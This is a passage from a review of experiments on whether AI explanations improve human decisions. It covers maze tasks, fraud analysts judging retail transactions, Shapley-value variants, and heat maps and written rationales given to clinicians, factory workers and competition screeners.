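Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to make students more cautious, but explanations of wrong advice led to a loss of 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation. The standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that showing probabilities did not prevent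 the loss than that it increased the loss.

Other recent experiments had only partly similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but much of the increase was on its wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Results were somewhat better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations increased the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on the form of the advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. The gain therefore came from following right advice more often, and there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

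In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people decided once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. The experiment found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the prediction was right, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule this out. Explanations often, but not always, increase agreement with both right and wrong advice.

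### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI when checking its answer takes too much effort for too little reward. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time.

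In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. The highlights made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) they reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy. Checking the path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, so people gain little from the explanation there, but it takes much less effort than solving a large maze from scratch.

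The form of the explanation also affected over-reliance. Some participants received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it through the maze themselves. Their over-reliance was higher than that of participants who saw the path highlighted, and no different from that of participants who had no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Experiments with low pay may therefore overestimate how much people would over-rely on AI when a mistake mattered to them.

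These results could explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for highlights to save much effort, and that the written arguments about logic questions were too hard to check. Only 17 of the 409 comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed described using an explanation to check the classifier's reasoning. This fits the suggestion, but neither team tested it by making the same explanations easier to check.

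Real explanations rarely make the AI's mistakes as obvious as a path through a wall does. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations and acknowledge that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true. A path also helps people whether or not it describes how the AI found the exit, so an explanation could do well in this test despite low fidelity or fail it despite perfect fidelity.

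A Shapley value can accurately describe how much a missed payment contributed to the classifier's score for a loan applicant, but a loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant will repay. It could still save the officer some work by pointing to a fact worth checking, such as a missed payment that another lender had recorded by mistake.

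## Three studies of fraud analysts at work

Online retailers employ fraud analysts to decide whether to accept suspicious purchases. Like a loan officer, an analyst works with a classifier's score and a file of facts, and an explanation might save time by showing which facts to check. Three linked studies tested whether explanations help people with this kind of work. Researchers from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, took part in all three, and the same three professional analysts reviewed transactions in the first two.

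### Four requirements

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues set out four requirements for testing whether an explanation is useful in practice: the real task, real data, real users, and a design that isolates the explanation's effect. They credit the list to *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which criticized most explanation methods for addressing standard problems with no clear use or intended user.

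The real task includes the organisation's own measure of success. A retailer wants to protect its revenue, so a count of correct decisions may not be enough. Real data come from where people will use the classifier, and may have thousands of features with complicated relationships. Real users do the task for a living, so they know enough to make sense of an explanation, and their unaided decisions are a realistic baseline for judging the classifier.

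To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study must compare the model's output with and without the explanation, on enough cases to detect a difference. In 2018, Scott Lundberg and colleagues tested a system that warned five anesthesiologists when a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. The anesthesiologists did better with explained warnings than with their own judgement alone. But nobody received the warnings without explanations, so the improvement could have come entirely from the warnings. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue in the shorter version of their paper, published in 2024, that every existing evaluation violates at least one of the four requirements.

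### An experiment with equal numbers of frauds and good purchases

One of the evaluations they criticise is the first of the fraud studies, *How can I choose an explainer?* by Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021). Earlier work on fraud had sometimes simulated the analysts, which risks building in the developers' assumptions about how analysts behave. Jesus and colleagues used real analysts, real transactions and a classifier already deployed at an online retailer.

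The classifier is a type of random forest that gives each transaction a fraud score. The retailer's system automatically accepts transactions with low scores and declines those with high scores, and analysts review the rest. They can look at details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the customer's last transaction.

In the first stage of the experiment, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In the second they also saw the classifier's score, and in the third an explanation was added. The explanations came from LIME, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for such models. Each explanation listed six features, coloured red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it. Jesus and colleagues selected the transactions so that about half were fraudulent.

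| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

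The analysts were most accurate without any help from the classifier. The score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant, even at the threshold of 0.10 that Jesus and colleagues used, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, which makes the two studies seem to contradict each other more than they do.

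These figures are hard to apply to the analysts' normal work because the share of fraud in the experiment was unrealistic. Around half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts usually review. With the score alone, they declined only about 22% of the transactions in the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have been expecting far less fraud than there was.

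The share of fraud in the sample can change which condition has the highest accuracy. Suppose the analysts had caught the same percentage of frauds and blocked the same percentage of good purchases, but only 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with the three kinds of explanation. Accuracy would have been higher with explanations than with the data alone because analysts who saw explanations blocked fewer good purchases, and good purchases would have made up most of the sample.

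Jesus and colleagues also compared the three methods' explanations with one another. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their listed features, but LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. The analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods.

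### Mistakes measured in money

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. For a retailer, accepting a fraudulent purchase usually costs more than blocking a good one of the same value, and a mistake about a $1,000 purchase costs more than one about a $10 purchase. For the second study, Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore devised a measure called percent dollar regret:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions

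To calculate it, they had to estimate what each decision is worth. Accepting a good purchase of value v brings in v immediately and, by their estimate, another 3v from the same customer later, for a total of 4v. They based the later 3v on the retailer's records, in which customers returned an average of 2.3 times in a year.

If an analyst blocks a legitimate purchase of value v, the customer may pay with another card. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, worth 3v. The expected loss is therefore 0.5v + 0.1 × 3v, or 0.8v. They set the loss from a missed fraud at 3v, to cover the goods, a surcharge from the card processors and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a fraud neither earns nor loses anything.

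Suppose an analyst reviews two good purchases and one fraud, each worth $100. With perfect decisions, the retailer would earn $400 from each good purchase, or $800 in total. If the analyst's only mistake is to block one good purchase, accuracy is two-thirds, the loss is $80 and the regret is 10%. If the only mistake is to accept the fraud, accuracy is still two-thirds, but the loss is $300 and the regret is 37.5%.

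The difference matters more when fraud is rare. An analyst who accepted every transaction in the normal review queue would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud. If all transactions had the same value, the regret would be about 13%.

The measure's main weakness is that it depends on estimates, which Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts. They tested whether other reasonable values would change the result. For example, they varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times its value, and the value of the customer's future business from zero to five times the purchase. No combination produced a statistically significant difference between conditions.

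### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. They kept the normal 15% share of fraud and showed 500 transactions in each condition. The analysts could also escalate a transaction to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would always decide correctly but take ten minutes, and they added those ten minutes to the decision time.

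They also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed randomly chosen features from the data. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4, and coloured them red or green at random.

| Information shown | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
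| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

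This time, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. They became more accurate by blocking fewer good purchases, which is the cheaper mistake to correct. They caught about the same share of frauds as before, so regret did not fall significantly. Their accuracy stayed below 85% in every condition, and accepting every purchase would have been more accurate.

Most of the time saved with the score came from fewer escalations. The analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions without the score and 2.2% with it. At ten minutes per escalation, this difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction. The analysts' own reviewing time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

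Adding real explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations. The average time rose from 51 seconds with the score alone to between 58 and 67 seconds with an explanation. The increase was statistically significant for SHAP (16 seconds) and TreeInterpreter (14 seconds) but not for LIME (6 seconds). Because the retailer also wants fast decisions, Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made matters worse.

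The analysts may have taken longer partly because they were in an experiment. Some seem to have checked the feature values in the explanations against the rest of the file, which they might not have done in their normal work. But reading the explanations also took time, and there is no sign that it improved their decisions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations had no effect on how much fraud the analysts caught. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 transactions include about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and 29 or 30 with each kind of real explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, but 75 frauds are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) only for decision time, where it was almost 70% for the slowdown they observed with explanations.

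### Fixed order and practice

The order of the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. The analysts always worked without the score first, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. They accepted 71.7% of transactions without the score, 80.8% with it, 83.1% with SHAP, and about 86% with the two placebos. The added information may have changed their decisions, or they may have become more willing to accept transactions as the experiment went on. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and greater willingness to accept would also have lowered the share of frauds caught.

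The order may also explain why the analysts took longer with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end, the analysts had learned to ignore explanations that did not help. The difference of 11 seconds comes almost entirely from the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. The analysts escalated about 16 of 500 transactions with SHAP and 6 with random features.

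A better design would assign different analysts to different conditions at random, or vary the order of the conditions between analysts. The first option was impractical with only three analysts, so both research teams randomised the transactions instead. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used regression to adjust for differences in speed between the analysts, and the slowdowns with SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained. One unusually slow analyst is therefore less likely to have caused the result, but three people are too few to tell how other fraud analysts would behave.

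The interviews after the experiment suggest that the slowdown depends partly on each analyst's habits. One analyst stopped using explanations that made no sense and became faster. Another read and double-checked them, but expected to speed up after learning to trust them. The slowdown could be much smaller or larger at a company where most analysts worked like one of these two.

### Placebos and confidence

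The placebo conditions were an unusual precaution. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, most studies with people use a comparison group that receives no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises this practice.

In this experiment, the analysts' decisions were about equally good with the real explanations and with the placebos, so there was no benefit to test with the placebos. The placebos were more useful for interpreting the analysts' ratings of their own decisions. After each transaction, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and whether they had enough information.

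| Information shown | "I'm sure" (5 out of 5) | Good information (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| Data, score and LIME | 36% | 68% |

The analysts were more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. They rated the information much worse than in any other condition, even though they still had all the transaction data and the score. The analysts could therefore recognise a bad explanation, unlike many users of the meal-planning app that Eiband and colleagues tested.

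The analysts saw the placebos last, so practice alone can't explain why they were more confident with the real explanations. Practice could still explain some of the differences between the real explanations. For instance, the analysts were most confident with LIME in this experiment, although in the first experiment they had found it less helpful than the other methods for deciding quickly.

Although the analysts' confidence increased, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant change in how often they escalated cases. The analysts would have escalated fewer if they had felt sure enough to decide more cases themselves. A retailer that asked only for ratings would have concluded that the explanations were worth adding.

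The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the file, and information about how accurate similar explanations had been. One suggested collecting the important facts in a single window to avoid scrolling. These suggestions are consistent with Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking much easier. Neither fraud experiment tested the suggested changes.

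### Eight versions of Shapley values

The analysts might have seen the wrong kind of explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) examined whether the definition of the Shapley value matters. They compared eight ways of choosing the baseline, which supplies a stand-in for each missing feature.

The researchers recruited 37 people, who together completed 3,735 case reviews. Each case came with a risk score from one of two types of classifier. The participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Every explanation used the same display, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". The same people also reviewed cases without explanations, and the researchers randomised the conditions to avoid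 the fixed order of the earlier experiments.

This was only partly an in-context test. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets was about fraud. The others covered risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, and income. The study had many more participants than the earlier experiments but met the requirement for real users much less fully.

The table reports odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if people reported strong confidence in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean they did so in about 51% of cases with one. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with having no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

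| Version | Stand-in for a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value within the allowed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values taken separately from different cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
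| Conditional | Values from cases similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a chosen answer | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions significantly changed accuracy, but the estimates for individual versions are imprecise. For the conditional version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so that version could have made decisions moderately more or less accurate. Most versions had little effect on the time people spent on a typical case, but the zero baseline increased it by about 16%.

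Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of automation bias, a tendency to defer to a computer's recommendation. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason to worry, but the researchers do not report whether people followed more of the classifier's wrong answers. A change in confidence also does not always change behaviour. In the second fraud experiment, the analysts became more confident but did not escalate fewer cases.

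The study also calculated two of these explanations less accurately than the rest. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values for all eight versions, because this was fast and because they wanted any differences between versions to come from the definitions and not from the software. For the counterfactual version, the network's most important feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation only 53% of the time. The figure was 63% for the conditional version and at least 80% for the others. The counterfactual and conditional versions were also the two that raised confidence most, so the extra confidence may be a response to these particular estimates and might not occur with exact values.

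### Proxy measures in the same study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also calculated proxy measures for each version, including deletion and insertion tests, stability and the L1/L2 ratio. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test and the filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test, but these two versions had the lowest ratings for clarity. The filtered conditional version concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, so judged by complexity alone it should have been easy to read.

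The researchers then analyzed individual cases, adjusting for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the proxy measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. They report that people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on fewer features. This is some of the first evidence from people about how concentrated an attribution should be, and it gives developers no reason to prefer a more concentrated one.

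The result is less damaging to fidelity measures. An accurate explanation of an odd classifier may well be confusing, and it should not make people confident in a doubtful score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the proxies only against clarity and confidence. It would be more worrying if high-fidelity explanations led to no better decisions than low-fidelity ones, but they did not test this, and since no version clearly changed accuracy, a proxy would have had little difference in accuracy to predict.

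### Past transactions and one industry

All the cases in the three studies were historical or came from existing datasets. This let the researchers compare decisions with known outcomes, but nobody lost money or a customer through a mistake. In the second experiment, one analyst said the work was much less stressful than normal because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available. The analysts also said their goals change in practice. For example, a manager may want faster decisions during the November sales, so no single regret formula can describe good work throughout the year.

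The analysts received no feedback during the second experiment, whereas in their jobs they regularly learn which cases they got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts might learn to use explanations better if they received feedback. They propose giving analysts a training period and a performance review with each kind of explanation before measuring its effect.

Fraud review may also be an especially hard setting for explanations, because analysts mainly review transactions the classifier is unsure about. An explanation of an uncertain score may contain little that could settle whether the transaction is fraudulent. Doctors or loan officers who see every case, including those the classifier is sure about, might benefit more or less from explanations than fraud analysts do.

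The two experiments with professional analysts used only feature attributions. Newer systems can instead give an analyst a written account of a case. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes one in which a language model investigates a transaction and produces a transcript of its work. According to the paper, a study with fraud analysts is still needed to find out whether the transcripts improve reviews or save time.

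## Tests in factories, clinics and selection panels

The fraud analysts did not make clearly better decisions with explanations than with the classifier's score alone. Other researchers have made the same comparison with factory workers, doctors and competition judges, and a few found sizeable gains. Explanations could therefore be well worth having in some tasks, even though the average effect Haag calculated is small.

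### Defective products and lung lesions

The largest gain comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked all the available workers on one shift to sort 200 product images each into faultless and defective within 35 minutes. The workers made 9,600 assessments, which implies that 48 took part. They all saw a picture of a faultless product and the classifier's quality score, from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the defect seemed to be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays each (5,650 assessments), with the same two kinds of help.

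The main measure was balanced accuracy, which in the factory task is the average of the share of defective products caught and the share of faultless products passed. Someone who gives the same answer every time scores 50%.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
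| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and people took about as long with heat maps as without them. Senoner and colleagues report a fivefold fall in the factory workers' median error rate, but the average fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%.

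The factory classifier alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and its error rates imply that it misclassified at most 14 of the 200 images. Workers who saw only its score did worse than the classifier, while those with heat maps did slightly better. Most of the improvement came from trusting the classifier when it was right. With heat maps, the average worker followed about ten more correct predictions and corrected one or two more mistakes.

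The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heat maps, so their whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they saw lesions in about 32% of the clear X-rays with the score alone and 23% with heat maps. But with heat maps they also accepted more of the classifier's mistakes (49.2% compared with 42.3%), whereas in the factory heat maps reduced this kind of over-reliance.

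### Skin lesions and brain scans

Explanations have helped dermatologists less. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) argue that a heat map shows which area of an image a classifier relied on, but not which features in that area. A dermatologist who sees a suspicious feature there will assume that the classifier used it, and may be mistaken. The researchers therefore built a system that names the features dermatologists look for and marks where it found them. Compared with predictions alone, these explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. The researchers also studied diagnostic accuracy, but their summary of the results mentions no gain over predictions alone.

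A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with the system's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

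An improvement of 2.8 percentage points on 16 images is less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists always saw the explanations after they had already diagnosed the same images once, so some may have improved because they looked again. A comparison group that twice saw the predictions without explanations would have shown how much a second look helped.

Explanations added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in a study with a similar order. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues published the experiment in 2024, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a review of 51 studies. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a classifier's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was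 not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons saw the heat maps last and any benefit from looking at the scans again would have been credited to the maps. When neurosurgeons changed a decision because of an explanation, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heat maps nor heat maps with added numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation algorithm did not cause this result. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

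The review suggests that similar cases, altered images and medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. The evidence for this is still thin. The study it rates as most rigorous found that people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map, but its 118 participants had no medical expertise, and it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, not diagnostic accuracy. In a study that did measure accuracy, showing similar cases raised it from 78.8% to 80.9%, but only 16 clinicians took part.

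### Written explanations for radiologists

Language models can give doctors an argument for a diagnosis instead of a coloured picture. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of the argument matters. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

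One group worked without help. The other three each saw the output of GPT-4, now an old model, in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
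| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the step-by-step format significantly improved accuracy over no help. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with it than with the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

However, the radiologists who saw step-by-step arguments also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason at length. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with step-by-step arguments, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with short answers, and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. But this comparison excluded the cases where the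 help could make the most difference. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistically adjusted analysis of all the cases, so it remains unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation.

The table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step arguments as with short answers, and GPT-4 was wrong in only four or five cases in each of these formats. The evidence against the list of five diagnoses is stronger. Radiologists who saw five possibilities may have stopped looking for others.

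### Doctors and lay people judging skin images

The same explanation may affect doctors and patients differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both groups, though on different tasks. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for that version.

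In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged every image both with and without help from a classifier that was right about ten of the 12. The help always included the classifier's prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, people saw only these or also saw a GradCAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

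| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped people most when the classifier was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant, but people's overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of help. If people responded the same way to a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would be less accurate on average with written explanations than with predictions alone.

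The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, without a list of answers. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. The classifier's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT News that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. They did on average, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

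Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who swapped a wrong diagnosis for the classifier's wrong one would get the same score.

Xu and colleagues base a second argument on 320 medical students who did the same task. They classed a participant as "deferential" if that person was right only about images the classifier also got right. More students than physicians met this definition. However, this definition would also include someone who ignored the classifier and found the remaining images too difficult. The comparison shows that students did worse when the classifier failed, but not that they trusted it more.

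Written explanations may still have helped the physicians judge when their diagnoses were likely to be right. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy when they worked without help (a correlation of 0.08), but moderately related when they had written explanations (0.49). A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist, so the explanations could be useful even without a gain in accuracy.

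### Screening entries to a competition

Some expert decisions have no correct answer to score against. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, has to decide which entries deserve a full review. In an early version of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They used standard criteria, some objective and some subjective.

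GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry with either kind of recommendation than without one. The rationale made no significant difference when the criteria were objective. When the criteria were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

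Screeners who follow GPT-4 more often do not necessarily choose better entries. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produces both its recommendation and its rationale by generating plausible text, so the rationale may not describe how the model reached the recommendation. A screener could check a claim that an entry lacked a working prototype, but had no obvious way to check a claim that it was not innovative enough. Rationales therefore seem to have influenced screeners most where they were hardest to check.

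The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed GPT-4's mistakes, or screeners who already disagreed may have looked for reasons.

### Explanations that people can check at a glance

The factory workers could compare the place marked on the heat map with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a component was missing. The fraud analysts had no equally quick check. An attribution might highlight an unusual email address, but honest customers have unusual addresses too. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about easy checking may therefore extend from mazes to expert work. If so, explanations would improve experts' decisions when the experts can quickly check them against the case.

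The brain scan results are consistent with this. The neurosurgeons could presumably see the tumour without a heat map, and knowing which part of it influenced the classifier may have told them little about its grade.

The results for X-rays and mammograms fit less well. Heat maps mark places on these images too, yet they did not help radiologists reject wrong predictions. A marked shadow on a lung may be harder to judge than an empty space on a circuit board. The lay people who saw similar skin images could compare them with the mole, but probably didn't know which differences mattered. If so, how easy an explanation is to check depends on the user as well as the format.

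The factory result may have other causes. The classifier was very accurate, and workers without heat maps often overruled it when it was right, so they had a lot to gain from trusting it more. The heat maps may also have helped workers search for small defects, regardless of the maps' fidelity.

None of these experiments with experts varied how easy an explanation was to check and kept everything else the same. The factory would be a good place to try this. One group of workers could see the heat map, a second could read the same location in words, and a third could see a placebo map marking a random place. If the second group did worse than the first, the effort of checking would matter. The third group would show whether the map had to mark the right place to help.

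### Replayed cases and live work

Like the fraud analysts, nearly all these experts worked on cases that someone had already settled. The tests differed in which parts of the job they left out.

| Test | What people worked on | Difference from the job |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | Labelled product images, in a copy of the factory's own inspection task | Images on a screen, within a set time |
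| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | Labelled chest X-rays | Only one question, whether a lesion was visible |
| Dermatologists (Chanda and colleagues, 2025) | Images of melanomas and moles | Two possible diagnoses |
| Neurosurgeons (Jin and colleagues) | 25 brain scans | Each scan read under three conditions in turn |
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Published quiz cases | A short description in place of a full record |
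| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Skin images | No examination or medical history |
| Screeners (Lane and colleagues) | Real entries to that year's competition | A web application built for the experiment |

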